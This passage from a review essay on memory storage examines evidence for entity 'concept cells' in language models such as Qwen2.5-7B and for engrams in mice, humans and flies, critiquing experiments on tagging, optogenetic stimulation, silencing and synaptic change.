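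They chose 200 popular entities and wrote prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They then recorded the activation of every neuron in the MLP blocks at the last token of the name. For each neuron, z is the number of standard deviations by which its activation differs from its average over 399 generic prompts. The stability score is

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

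with both calculated over the prompts about one entity. The neuron with the highest score is the candidate cell for that entity.

In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 99% of the top-ranked neurons were in layers 0–5. The method does not favour early layers, so this pattern is real. The choice of individual neurons is less reliable, because Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity and their score rewards neurons with similar z-values on both. A neuron with z-values of 10 and 8 scores 81, while one with 3.01 and 2.99 scores 900. Among roughly half a million neurons, some will have two nearly equal values by chance.

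The score also doesn't compare one entity with another. In the published list, Japan shares its cell with the Empire of Japan, Madrid with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy with Helen of Troy. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the activations were measured at that word, so these cells may respond to the word rather than to the entity. But most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same cell, "FBI" shared a cell with its full form, and the name of Paris led to the same cell in several scripts, which is hard to explain if each cell responds to a single word.

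Yona and colleagues next tested whether the cells affect recall by multiplying each cell's activation by factors as low as −3. For the Obama cell, this reduced recall of facts about Obama from 1 to 0.123 on their scale, while recall of facts about Trump stayed at 0.996. The effect was similarly selective for 131 of the 200 cells. They describe this as evidence that the cells are necessary, but multiplying by −3 does much more than remove a cell, because it reverses and triples the cell's usual contribution to the residual stream. A model might recall the facts normally with the cell set to zero and still fail when the cell's activation is multiplied by −3.

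To find out whether a cell could evoke an entity, they replaced the name in a question with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?" They set the activations at X to an average over many entities and then activated the cell. An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens. With the real name in place, the model answered 109 of 262 questions correctly. On those 109:

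| What the model received in place of the name | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Average entity only | 1.8 |
| Average entity plus another entity's cell | 1.8 |
| Average entity plus the right cell | 63.3 |

Using one cell worked for 41 of the 79 entities in this test, and using several worked for only one more. But the experimenters tried strengths from 1 to 200 times the cell's usual difference from the average, and kept the best strength for each entity. The 63.3% is therefore partly a result of tuning, and may involve activations far stronger than any the model normally produces.

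After further training to follow instructions, the neuron was the same for 190 of the 200 entities. The results were much weaker in other model families. In the comparison below, activating up to five neurons counts as successful if it restores the answer to at least 30% of its usual probability and clearly beats the controls.

| Model | Cells with selective suppression (of 200) | Entities for which activation also worked |
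|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

The top cells in these other families were also spread over more and deeper layers. In OLMo, suppressing a cell also harmed recall of the control entity. In Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the Qwen family, the top cells were still concentrated in early layers, but the causal results were weaker. Since all 200 entities were popular, the experiments don't show whether any of these models has cells for obscure ones.

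### What one neuron can evoke

Even if activating one neuron in Qwen is enough to make the model name Obama's wife, the neuron need not contain her name. An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, and its activation sets only the vector's size and sign. The vector is otherwise the same whether the question is about Obama's wife or his birthplace, so later layers must combine it with the question to produce the right answer. Those layers would respond identically if an experimenter added the same vector directly, without changing the neuron's activation. Yona and colleagues accordingly describe these neurons as access points to facts that distributed circuits supply.

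In a single case study, they changed the model's answer for the name of Obama's wife by adding a specially optimised vector to the activations at the cell's layer. This is not evidence that the cell itself held the name.

The studies of human concept cells above show that seeing or recalling a person makes the cell fire. They did not stimulate single concept cells, so they have no result comparable to the 63.3%. If millions of cells respond to each concept, activating one might have no noticeable effect.

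Brain damage gives a separate reason to doubt that these cells contain what a person knows. Arruda and Quian Quiroga report that after his surgery, H.M. performed about as well as other people on tests of general knowledge, apart from subtle deficits that researchers later attributed to damage elsewhere. They propose that concept cells point to details held in the neocortex, such as what a person looks and sounds like. This resembles Gershman and colleagues' idea that the hippocampus holds keys and the cortex holds values.

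## Can the memory of one event be found in a brain?

Concept cells fire when a person recalls someone, but recordings alone cannot show whether the memory depends on those cells. In mice, experimenters can mark the neurons that were active during one experience and switch them on or off days later. Most of these experiments target the hippocampus, much of which H.M. lost. Most also use contextual fear conditioning, in which a mouse receives electric shocks to its feet in a particular chamber and freezes in fear when it returns there.

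Many neurons are active during any experience, and some may have nothing to do with the memory of it. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (Colón, Famuyide and Eisch, 2026) therefore sets two conditions for calling a group of neurons an engram. Silencing the group should impair recall, and reactivating it should evoke recall. The usual definition also requires that learning changed the cells, and neither test shows this.

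### How to tag a cell that was active

The method relies on genes such as c-fos, which neurons switch on after a burst of activity. Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, applied it to the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus where only 2–4% of the main cells are active in any one place. They proceeded as follows:

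1. They bred mice in which any neuron that switches on c-fos also makes a protein called tTA.
2. They injected a virus into the dentate gyrus and implanted an optical fibre above it. The virus carried the gene for channelrhodopsin, a channel that makes a neuron fire when blue light hits it. A neuron can use this gene only if it contains tTA.
3. They fed the mice doxycycline, a drug that blocks tTA, so that no neuron made the channel.
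4. They took the drug out of the food for two days and then gave the mice shocks in chamber B. Neurons that were active in this period made the channel.
5. They put the drug back to stop further tagging. From the next day, they could make the tagged neurons fire with pulses of light.

To silence cells, experimenters follow the same steps with a gene for a light-sensitive protein that prevents firing.

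### Freezing in a safe place

Liu and colleagues tested the mice in chamber A, where nothing bad had happened to them. Each 12-minute session alternated between three minutes without light and three minutes with light pulsing 20 times per second. Before training in chamber B, the mice hardly froze in A, with or without light. Afterwards, they froze about 15% of the time when the light was on, and significantly less when it was off.

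This light-driven freezing is weak compared with the roughly 60% that mice typically show when they return to the place where they were shocked. Taking the drug away for one day instead of two raised it to about 25%, and at least halved the number of cells tagged in mice that stayed in their home cage. Tagging and lighting both sides of the brain, instead of one, raised it to about 35%. These groups had only five and six mice.

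The controls are more persuasive than the size of the effect. Mice that explored chamber B without shocks had about as many tagged cells as the shocked mice, but light did not make them freeze. Light also had no effect on shocked mice whose tagged cells made only a fluorescent protein. In another group, Liu and colleagues tagged the cells active in a third place, C, and then gave the shocks in B with tagging switched off. These mice had a fear memory and light-sensitive cells, but the cells had been tagged in C, not B, and light did not significantly increase freezing. A general startle from the light, or a readiness to freeze after shocks, would have shown up in one of these groups.

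It is less certain what information the cells hold. Liu and colleagues think that the dentate gyrus represents the chamber and that the amygdala links this representation to the shock. If so, the light reminds the mouse of chamber B, and this memory triggers the fear. They also point out that activating other parts of the hippocampus might evoke the memory equally well, so the experiment does not show that recall requires these cells.

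### A memory of something that did not happen

If the tagged cells represent a place, activating them while an animal is somewhere else should allow it to associate a new event with that place. Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, tagged dentate gyrus cells while mice explored a harmless chamber, A. The next day, they shocked the mice in chamber B while using light to activate the cells tagged in A. The mice later froze in A, where they had never been shocked, but not in a third chamber, C. Mice given the same training without light did not become afraid of A.

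The mice with the false memory froze less in B, where they had actually been shocked, than mice trained without light. Ramirez and colleagues suggest that the chamber the mice were in and the one they were artificially made to recall competed for the association with the shock.

The same procedure failed in CA1, a later stage of the hippocampus. Ramirez and colleagues found that about 1% of the dentate gyrus cells active in one chamber were also active in another, compared with 30% in CA1. Activating the CA1 cells for chamber A therefore also activates many cells that respond to other places. Ramirez and colleagues also discuss an earlier experiment in which Garner and colleagues tagged cells throughout the forebrain and used a drug to activate them for much longer. Those mice froze only when they were in the real chamber while the tagged cells were artificially activated. The effect of activating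 tagged cells evidently depends on how well the tag distinguishes one experience from others.

This experiment comes close to the editable localisation of a memory, since the mice acquired a lasting new association with a place the experimenters chose. But the experimenters controlled only which cells would be active during the shock. The brain then made the lasting change, possibly in the amygdala or anywhere else that receives signals from the tagged cells.

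### Silencing the cells during recall

In *Hippocampal Memory Traces Are Differentially Modulated by Experience, Time, and Adult Neurogenesis*, Denny, Kheirbek and colleagues (2014) tested whether recall requires the tagged cells. They tagged cells using a different gene, Arc, and a drug that makes the tag permanent. Two weeks after fear conditioning, they put each mouse back in the training chamber for six minutes and silenced its tagged cells for the first three.

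The mice froze less than control mice while the dentate gyrus cells were silenced, but as much as the controls when the light went off. The silencing had therefore blocked recall, or its expression, without destroying the memory. Silencing cells in CA3, the next stage of the hippocampus, also reduced freezing in the first minute, but the reduction was not significant over the full three minutes. In a second experiment with a different silencing protein, it was significant over the full three minutes.

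To check that it mattered which cells they silenced, Denny and colleagues tagged a similar number of cells while the mice were in an unrelated place and silenced those instead. Freezing did not change. This is also evidence against the kind of general disturbance that Otchy and colleagues found when they silenced whole regions, although the control used only nine or ten mice for each part of the hippocampus and could have missed a modest effect.

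Most of the tagged cells were not active again when the mice returned to the chamber. In CA3, the overlap between cells active at training and cells active at recall five days later was about 4%. This was higher than in mice that visited a new chamber, so the overlap carries information about the memory. But the silencing experiments switched off a large group of cells, only a small part of which normally takes part in recall, and they cannot show which cells mattered.

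### Does freezing show what the mouse remembers?

Freezing alone is a poor measure of what a mouse remembers, because a mouse that remembers being shocked in chamber B and a mouse that feels a vague alarm would both freeze. The case for a specific memory therefore rests on where the mice freeze and on the experiments that measured other behaviour.

Ramirez and colleagues tagged cells that were active while mice were in one of two connected chambers, and later activated those cells while shocking the mice elsewhere. When the mice could move freely between the chambers, they avoided the one where the cells had been tagged. General fear would not have made them avoid that chamber in particular. Other experiments don't involve fear. In *A short-term memory trace persists for days in the mouse hippocampus*, mice received training too weak for them to remember an object's position the next day.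 Activating the outputs of their tagged CA3 cells made them spend more time exploring an object that had been moved, as mice do when they remember where it used to be. *Cellular tagging as a neural network mechanism for behavioural tagging* reports the reverse test, in which silencing CA1 cells tagged in the place where mice had encountered an object made them worse at recognising the object.

Sarma, Paraciani and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring access to long-term social recognition memories disrupted by sleep deprivation*, tested whether mice remembered another mouse. A mouse normally prefers to explore a stranger rather than its cagemate, but loses this preference once it has got to know the stranger. Mice kept awake for six hours after the meeting treated the other mouse as a stranger again the next day. When the experimenters activated the tagged dentate gyrus cells shortly before the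 test, the sleep-deprived mice explored that mouse and their cagemate equally.

In this experiment, a lack of preference counts as memory, so anything that made the mice less curious could look like a recovered memory. Control mice without a working light-sensitive channel rule out an effect of the light itself, but not an effect of stimulating cells in general. Sarma and colleagues claim from this experiment only that the tagged cells are sufficient to restore recognition, because those cells were active during the whole meeting, which included the cagemate. They also report selectively retrieving individual social memories in later experiments.

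### Splitting a fear engram by moment

The length of the tagging period is a more serious problem. Liu and colleagues' mice spent two days off the drug, and training took up only a small part of that time, so the tag could also have marked cells that were active during other experiences. In *Hippocampal neurons with stable excitatory connectivity become part of neuronal representations*, an Arc-based method tagged 50% of CA1 neurons in mice that explored an enriched cage for two hours, and 20% in mice that stayed in their home cages. As many as two in five of the cells tagged in the exploring mice might therefore have been unrelated to the exploration.

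Control groups with the same tagging period address part of this objection. If stray cells caused the freezing, the mice that received no shocks should have frozen too. But these controls cannot separate the moments within the experience. The mouse explores the chamber, feels the shock, freezes and moves about again, and a tag that lasts for hours marks cells active at any of these moments.

In *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning*, Pouget, Morier and colleagues (2026) tagged cells within seconds. Their method marks a neuron only if blue light reaches it while its calcium level is high, which happens when it fires. A camera followed each mouse, and a computer switched the tagging light on and off as the mouse started and stopped freezing. The team tagged CA1 cells at four moments of the training, using separate mice for each. The next day they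 either activated the tagged cells in a neutral chamber or silenced them in the training chamber.

| When the tagged cells were active | Driving them in a neutral chamber | Silencing them during recall |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first shock | No increase in freezing (12 mice) | No significant effect (12 mice) |
| During the shocks | More freezing (8 mice) | Less freezing (4 mice) |
| While the mouse was frozen | More freezing (14 mice) | Less freezing (6 mice) |
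| Outside bouts of freezing | No increase in freezing (8 mice) | No significant effect (7 mice) |

Pouget and colleagues found that driving tagged cells made mice freeze only if the cells had been active while the mouse was learning to fear a place. To test whether the "shock" cells simply signal pain, they tagged cells in mice that received a shock as soon as they entered a chamber, which does not teach them to fear the chamber. Driving those cells did not make the mice freeze. To test whether the "freezing" cells simply make the animal stand still, they tagged cells while mice froze by instinct at something passing overhead. Driving those cells had no effect either.

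In a separate experiment, Pouget and colleagues recorded CA1 in nine mice and sorted the cells into four groups by when they were active. The groups overlapped by about 1% on average. For shock and freezing cells, the overlap was no lower than chance would produce, so the brain may not be keeping those two groups apart. Fear conditioning had thus produced at least two largely separate groups of cells that each met both conditions for an engram.

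A group of neurons can be sufficient for recall when driven by light without being sufficient in ordinary recall, because light can drive neurons harder than natural recall does. This could explain why activating one group was enough for recall even though silencing either group impaired it. Suppose that a mouse freezes when it receives a total signal of at least 3 from CA1, and that each group normally supplies 2. Silencing one group leaves 2, so the mouse does not freeze. If light raises one group's signal to 4, that group can cause freezing alone. The real effects were a matter of degree, and there are other possible explanations, such as one group exciting the other.

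Recordings of ordinary recall fit less easily with the idea that an engram simply switches on again. When the mice returned to the training chamber, shock and freezing cells were no more active than the two groups that could not evoke the memory. Only the freezing cells stood out, because pairs of them still tended to fire together. Searching for the engram among the cells most active during recall would have missed both the shock and the freezing cells. Pouget and colleagues also tagged cells during recall. Cells active while the mouse was frozen and cells active while it was not could both evoke freezing the next day, and the two groups overlapped by about 15%, more than expected by chance.

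Silencing CA1 before the shock impaired the memory, so activity in that period was necessary for learning, even though activating the same cells later could not evoke the memory. Pouget and colleagues suggest that the shock changes which cells represent the chamber. That cannot always happen, because *Orchestrated ensemble activities constitute a hippocampal memory engram* reports successful recall from CA1 cells tagged a day before the shock, while the mice were only exploring.

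### One memory in many regions

In the experiments described so far, researchers looked for the memory in a part of the brain they had chosen in advance. Roy, Park and colleagues (2022) searched 247 regions of the mouse brain in *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed*. They made the brains transparent, imaged them whole under a microscope and used a program to count the cells that had switched on c-fos. They did this for mice that had stayed in their home cages, mice that had undergone fear conditioning and mice that had recalled it.

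Roy and colleagues ranked the regions with an "engram index". It roughly divides the rise in activity at training by the difference between activity at training and at recall, so a region scores highly if it was very active both times. In 117 regions, activity at both training and recall was significantly higher than in mice kept in their home cages. But the index compares numbers of active cells, and these might have been different cells each time. They therefore also tagged cells active at training and checked whether the same cells were active at recall three days later. In 88 regions, the tagged cells were active again more often than expected by chance. The two lists agreed for about 60% of regions.

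The researchers stimulated tagged cells in twelve regions to see which could evoke the memory. Stimulating the cells in CA1 and part of the amygdala, where earlier work had found engram cells, caused freezing as expected. So did stimulating them in seven new regions, chosen because they did well on both measures: three in the thalamus and one each in the hypothalamus, midbrain, brainstem and frontal cortex. Stimulating randomly tagged cells in these regions did not cause freezing. Tagged cells in two sensory areas that had failed both measures also produced no freezing when stimulated. The same was true of the mediodorsal thalamus, which had passed on the index but not on reactivation, so the list of 117 regions includes at least one that fails the behavioural test.

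Roy and colleagues also activated several regions at once, using a drug that excites tagged cells. Activating CA1 and the amygdala together produced more freezing than activating CA1 alone, and adding a region of the thalamus raised freezing to about the level of natural recall. Adding a fourth region made no further difference. This may partly explain why Liu and colleagues got only 15–35% freezing when they activated the dentate gyrus.

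Roy and colleagues conclude that the brain stores the memory in a connected set of engrams spread over many regions. The results fit that conclusion, but would also fit a smaller number of stores with many routes in and out. Shining light on cells anywhere along such a route could make the mouse freeze. The midbrain region on their list, the periaqueductal grey, is well known to help produce freezing, and its activity also rose when the researchers stimulated tagged cells in CA1 or the amygdala. Its tagged cells could therefore be part of the path from memory to behaviour.

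Thompson and Krupa faced the same ambiguity in the cerebellum and resolved it by switching off one region during training. This would be hard to do for 117 regions, but without such a test, evoking the memory by shining light on a region does not show that the memory is stored there. The map does show that the memory can be evoked from more than one place.

### How unnatural is the light?

Pulses of light make the tagged cells fire together at a fixed rate, which they would rarely do on their own. Whether this evokes the memory can depend on the rate. In Roy and colleagues' mice, stimulating CA1 cells evoked the memory at 4 pulses per second but not at 20, while some other regions responded to rates close to those at which their cells normally fire. Ramirez and colleagues had used the same light settings for CA1 as for the dentate gyrus, so their failure to create a false memory in CA1 may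 be partly due to those settings, as well as to the overlap between the cells active in different places. A negative result from one stimulation rate is therefore weak evidence that a region holds no engram.

Three lines of evidence suggest that the memory is nevertheless real. Roy and colleagues compared activity in 15 regions after light-driven recall from CA1 with activity after natural recall. The two patterns were significantly correlated, although the light activated only some of the regions. The drug they used for the combined experiments also evoked freezing, and it makes tagged cells more excitable for a long time without imposing a rhythm. Finally, experiments that silence cells during natural recall do not need to imitate any pattern of firing.

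None of this shows that the artificial state is the same as remembering. Light may start a process that the rest of the brain completes, as a few notes can bring back a song. That would make the memory harder to locate, because the stimulated cells would need to contain only enough to start the process.

### Neurons tied to a single episode in people

In people, researchers have so far had to look for engrams of single events only by recording brain activity. *Decoding Individual Episodic Memory Traces in the Human Hippocampus* showed that a classifier could identify which of several memories a person was recalling from scans of their hippocampus, but such scans cannot show what single neurons do. According to indexing theory, some hippocampal neurons act as pointers to a whole episode. If you met a friend in a café, such a neuron would respond to that meeting, but not to the friend or the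 café in general.

Kolibius, Roux and colleagues (2023), in *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans*, looked for these neurons in people with electrodes implanted in the hippocampus. In the first experiment, 16 participants saw a picture of an animal with two other pictures, such as a face and a place, and imagined a vivid story that linked them. Later they saw the animal again and tried to recall the other two. For each neuron and each remembered story, the researchers calculated

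reinstatement = z(learning) × z(recall)

where z is the neuron's firing in standard deviations above its average. A neuron counted as episode-specific if this product exceeded 99% of the values from shuffled stories and both z-scores were above 1.645.

Of 585 neurons, 136 (23%) passed, 117 of them for a single story. Kolibius and colleagues warn that this share is a poor guide to how many neurons the brain devotes to an episode, because each neuron has another chance to pass with every story. If the risk of a false match were 1% per story, a neuron tested on 20 stories would have an 18% risk of at least one false match (1 − 0.99²⁰), before the second requirement reduced it. Shuffling the stories for all neurons produced significantly fewer matches than the real data did, which is better evidence that the matches were not all due to chance.

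A concept cell for the animal could pass the same test, because the animal appeared both times. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded cells that responded within a second of the animal's appearance. In a second experiment, with 14 other participants, they showed all the pictures again several times outside the memory task and excluded cells that responded to them. This left 38 episode-specific neurons out of 216. When the researchers loosened the definition of a concept cell so that 155 of the 216 neurons qualified, 36 episode-specific neurons remained.

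This seems to conflict with Rey and colleagues' finding that concept cells hardly ever distinguish between two stories about the same person. But Rey and colleagues studied cells that respond to a person, which Kolibius and colleagues excluded, so both kinds of cell may exist. Concept cells can also take part in new memories without being specific to one. In *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015) found that neurons responding to one picture began to respond to another within a few trials of the patient learning to associate the two.

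The evidence linking episode-specific neurons to successful memory is weak. Kolibius and colleagues found no significant number of these neurons for stories that participants forgot, but they had fewer forgotten stories to test. When they corrected for the smaller number, the difference between remembered and forgotten stories disappeared.

Tallman, Steinmetz and Wixted (2025), in *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus*, looked for a similar signal in recordings from 55 people who had to say whether they had seen a picture before. If a few neurons respond strongly to a few old pictures, the distribution of responses to old pictures should have a longer upper tail than the distribution for new ones. Responses to old pictures were more skewed in 736 hippocampal neurons (4.17 against 3.05), but the difference was not significant (p = 0.07). The difference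 was much larger for old pictures that had raised a neuron's firing when the person first saw them (6.79 against 3.05, p = 0.004), and the amygdala showed no such difference. The whole effect came from the strongest 0.25% of responses. An experimenter could easily miss a code this sparse with a few dozen electrodes, and would have very few cells to test by stimulation.

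## Is a memory kept in cells, in synapses or in the pattern of wiring?

Tagging shows that certain cells can evoke a memory, but not what learning changed in them. The usual candidate is the strength of their synapses. Neurons need new proteins to keep a synapse strong for long, and animals given a drug that blocks protein production just after learning show amnesia.

In 2015, researchers at MIT tested whether blocking protein production erases a memory. They tagged dentate gyrus cells that were active while mice received shocks in a chamber, then injected some of the mice with anisomycin, which blocks protein production. The next day, these mice froze much less in the chamber than mice given salt water. But when the researchers used light to activate the tagged cells in a harmless chamber, both groups froze equally. A day later the drugged mice still had amnesia in the original chamber,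 so the light had evoked the memory without restoring normal recall.

The researchers also found that, in undrugged mice, tagged cells had stronger synapses than their neighbours and more dendritic spines, the tiny bumps that receive most excitatory synapses. The drug abolished both differences but did not change the wiring between tagged cells. Those in the dentate gyrus were still more likely to connect to tagged cells in CA3 than to untagged ones. The researchers proposed that this pattern of connections stores the information, and that stronger synapses let ordinary cues retrieve it. Neuroscientists call an engram that has the connections but not the stronger synapses "silent".

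*Feedforward inhibition lets protein synthesis inhibitors block natural but spare optogenetic recall* (2026) proposes a circuit model of how an engram could fall silent. In feedforward inhibition, an incoming signal excites a cell and also excites neurons that inhibit it. Suppose a cue reaches a tagged cell through ten synapses of strength 2, and inhibition subtracts 15. The remaining 5 may be enough to make the cell fire. If a protein synthesis inhibitor keeps the synapses at strength 1, they supply only 10, which is less than the inhibition, and the cell stays quiet. Light can still make the cell fire because it acts on the cell directly.

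### A longer blockade

Hong (2026), in *Protein synthesis blockade prevents fear memory reactivation*, reports a case in which light also failed to reactivate a memory. The experiment used a fluorescent marker for synapses between engram cells to examine the connection from the lower part of CA1 to the basal amygdala. According to Asia Business Daily's *IBS Identifies Synaptic Strengthening Between Engram Cells as a Key Condition*, fear learning increased the number of these synapses and enlarged their spines, but hardly changed synapses between engram cells and other cells. The mice then received either one injection of anisomycin or four over six hours.

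| Treatment after learning | Number of synapses between engram cells | Size of their spines | Natural recall | Recall evoked by light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One injection | No significant reduction | Reduced | Impaired | Preserved |
| Four injections | Reduced | Reduced | Impaired | Absent |

The single injection reproduced the 2015 result. The four injections show that a memory does not survive every blockade of protein production. This is still consistent with the idea that wiring stores the memory, because the longer treatment also reduced the number of connections. Despite the study's title, a failure to strengthen synapses cannot by itself explain why light worked in only one of the groups, unless the spines were much smaller after four injections than after one.

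Members of the same laboratory got a similar result by combining two drugs. In *Comprehensive protein synthesis inhibition impairs natural and artificial memory recall*, Kim, Hong and Kaang (2026) used light to stimulate the fibres that run from tagged CA1 cells to the amygdala. The light increased freezing in all nine control mice and all eight mice that had received anisomycin alone. It produced no significant freezing in seven mice that had received both anisomycin and cycloheximide, which blocks protein production at a different step.

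A strong blockade might also interfere with tagging. Active neurons have to make a protein before the method can tag them, and Kim and colleagues injected the blocking drugs ten minutes before the drug that makes the tag permanent. If fewer cells became sensitive to light, stimulation could have failed even though the memory was intact. The 2015 researchers had checked that anisomycin did not reduce the number of light-sensitive cells, but the new study's main text gives no such count for the two-drug group.

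### Does the memory depend on stronger synapses?

Other experimenters have manipulated synaptic strength more directly. In *Synaptic Potentiation of Engram cells is Necessary and Sufficient*, Cardozo, Sousa and colleagues (2024) found that fear learning strengthened synapses onto engram cells in the amygdala for at least seven days. Disrupting the strengthening impaired recall, and extinction, in which an animal learns that a place is now safe, reversed it. *Long‐Term Memory Engrams From Development to Adulthood* (2025) describes an experiment by Goto and colleagues, who used light to stop spines from enlarging in the first 20 minutes after learning and found that the mice remembered less the next day.

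According to the US National Institutes of Health, Roberto Malinow's team used one pattern of light pulses to strengthen connections in a fear circuit and another to weaken them. This let them form a fear memory, remove it and bring it back.

These experiments show that recall depends on synaptic strength, but not whether the synapses hold the memory or only give access to it. The return of the memory in Malinow's experiment does not settle this. If the animal had learned only to fear one signal, a single strong pathway could be the entire memory, and strengthening that pathway again would recreate it. A memory of a particular place would presumably need a specific pattern of strengths, which strengthening the synapses indiscriminately could not restore. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, concluded that most studies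 supported a role for synapses but that the evidence was still not definitive.

### Do engram cells connect to one another?

Alternatively, the information may lie in which cells connect to which. Ortega-de San Luis, Pezzoli and Urrieta (2023) set out to test this hypothesis in *Engram cell connectivity as a mechanism for information encoding and memory function* by tracking how learning changes the connections between engram cells. A simple version of the hypothesis predicts that cells active during the same experience connect to one another more often than to other cells.

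Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*, looked for this preference with an electron microscope. During fear conditioning, they tagged cells in CA3 and CA1 with an enzyme that shows up as a dark stain. A week later, they reconstructed blocks of CA1 from three mice. Each block had about the volume of a cube 0.05 mm wide and contained roughly 200,000 synapses.

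Tagged CA3 fibres showed no strong preference for tagged CA1 cells. In one set of measurements, 15.1% of the spines contacted by tagged fibres were on tagged CA1 cells, compared with 14.7% for untagged fibres. Tags on cells unrelated to the memory do not easily explain this result. About 2.5% of cells carried the tag in untrained mice and about 9% in trained mice, so more than a quarter of the tagged cells may have been unrelated to the memory. But if the remaining tagged cells had been twice as likely to connect to one another, the figure for tagged fibres should still have been about 21%.

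Learning had also changed the fibres' terminals, the swellings where a fibre passes its signal on. Most terminals contact a single spine, but some, called multi-synaptic boutons, contact several, usually on different branches. These boutons were about 1.6 times as common on tagged fibres as on untagged ones, and 26% of those on tagged fibres contacted more than two spines, compared with 11% on untagged fibres. The total numbers of terminals and spines had not changed. In two mice that had explored the chamber without shocks, tagged and untagged fibres did not differ in this way.

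Tagged fibres also contacted larger spines than untagged fibres did, with a median volume about 1.3 times as high, whether or not the receiving cell was tagged. Hebbian learning depends on both cells, but here only the sending cell's history seemed to matter much.

An earlier experiment by Choi and colleagues, described in the 2025 review, found the opposite. CA3 and CA1 engram cells had selectively stronger connections two days after learning. Uytiepo and colleagues suggest that connections between engram cells may strengthen first and the changes they observed follow later. The two studies also used different methods, as Choi and colleagues used a fluorescent marker.

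Even a clear preference would not prove that learning created the connections. According to *GRASPing experience-dependent protein expression signatures enriched for hippocampal engram cell synapses* (2026), imaging of the same path over time showed that CA3 and CA1 cells that later joined an engram were already preferentially connected to each other. Learning then modified those synapses and added new ones. If the same is true of the dentate gyrus and CA3, some of the wiring that survived anisomycin in the 2015 experiment may have existed before the mouse first entered the chamber.

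### Losing half the synapses

Dendritic spines form and disappear, and many neuroscientists have assumed that memories last because the largest spines are stable. *Artificial hibernation reveals synaptic engram architecture associated with memory retention* (2026) tested this in mice that had entered a hibernation-like state. According to WPI-IIIS's *Artificial hibernation reveals secrets of long-term memory* (2026), from one of the institutes involved, neurons in the hippocampus fired about 70% less, and more than half of the synapses there disappeared. Having a large spine did not protect a synapse from elimination.

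The mice nevertheless remembered as well as before, and in some tests better. The researchers measured how much the mice froze in the training chamber and in a neutral one, and how often they chose correctly in a spatial task. They also recorded place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot, and found that these cells still represented the surroundings.

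By combining light and electron microscopy, the researchers found that hibernation was more likely to spare clustered engram synapses and spines in contact with multi-synaptic boutons. Kazumasa Tanaka, who led the research, concluded that "not every synapse matters", according to GEN, a biotechnology news site.

The result is strong evidence against the idea that a memory lasts because its large spines do, but it doesn't show that synaptic strength is irrelevant. The surviving synapses may have kept their strengths, and *How memories may survive hibernation* (Mackenzie, 2026) reports that the mice rapidly regrew the lost connections. Memory tests after hibernation may therefore be a poor measure of how well a mouse could remember with half its synapses missing. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) cites a study in which spines on hippocampal neurons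 vanished in the cold and reappeared in the same positions on rewarming. Something other than the spines must have marked those positions.

A memory can survive the loss of many synapses even if none are specially protected. Suppose that a neuron recognises a place by adding up signals from 10,000 equally strong synapses, and each synapse has a 50% chance of disappearing. About 5,000 will remain, usually give or take 100, so the neuron will receive half its normal input, with an error of about 2%. It could respond almost as before if it became twice as sensitive.

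WPI-IIIS states that memory retention depends on the arrangement of synapses and not on their individual strength. In the study's abstract, the arrangement is only "associated with" retention. To show that retention depends on the arrangement, an experimenter would have to remove the spared clusters, leave the other synapses alone and show that the memory was gone.

### Odour memory in the fruit fly

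The clearest link between a memory and known synapses comes from the fruit fly. A fly that receives electric shocks while it smells an odour will later avoid that odour. It learns this in the mushroom body, which has about 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells on each side of the brain. Each odour activates a different small set of these cells. Their fibres run through a series of compartments, where they contact output neurons that steer the fly towards or away from an odour.

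Dopamine neurons respond to the shock by releasing dopamine in particular compartments, where it weakens the synapses of whichever Kenyon cells are active at the time. The odour then excites that compartment's output neuron less, and if that neuron promotes approach, the fly turns away. The set of active Kenyon cells identifies the odour, and the compartment determines whether the fly treats it as good or bad. This memory consists largely of weakened synapses rather than strengthened ones.

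The small sets also limit interference. If each odour activates 100 of the 2,000 cells, two unrelated odours will share about five on average. Weakening the synapses for one odour will then affect only about a twentieth of the input from the other.

Experimenters can replace the shock by activating the dopamine neurons directly, and the fly then avoids the odour it was smelling at the time. This is closer to editable localisation than the false memories in mice, because the experimenter chooses both the odour and the compartment, and recordings show the predicted fall in the output neuron's response. But the experimenter does not choose which synapses change, since dopamine spreads through the compartment and the fly's own cells make the change. One lesson can also leave traces in several compartments. The memory is much simpler than a mouse's memory of a room, since the fly has learned only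 that an odour is bad.

### Representations that drift

Researchers who record the same brain area in mice for days or weeks often find that different neurons come to respond to the same stimulus or place, although the animal's behaviour stays the same. They call this representational drift. Uytiepo and colleagues cite a related finding from the brain-wide search by Roy and colleagues, in which only 16% of the CA1 cells active during fear learning were active again at recall.

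Drift doesn't necessarily disturb the rest of the brain. Suppose two neurons respond to a place with activity of 3 and 1, and a month later with 1 and 3. A downstream neuron that adds their activity receives 4 both times. An experimenter who recorded only the first neuron would think the representation had faded, and a decoder based on the difference between the two neurons would fail until the experimenter retrained it.

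Uytiepo and colleagues offer three possible reasons for drift, which could all be true. Each recall may activate a partly random sample of a larger network of cells, the cells may form connections with new partners, or the strengths of existing connections may shift. Their results best fit the first two, since tagged fibres mostly contacted untagged cells and had gained extra partners. The tagged CA1 cells had also become harder to excite a week after learning, which would make them less likely to take part in later recall. But stimulating the originally tagged cells with light can still evoke a memory days later, so a cell can stay linked to a memory even if natural recall usually bypasses it.

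### Astrocytes

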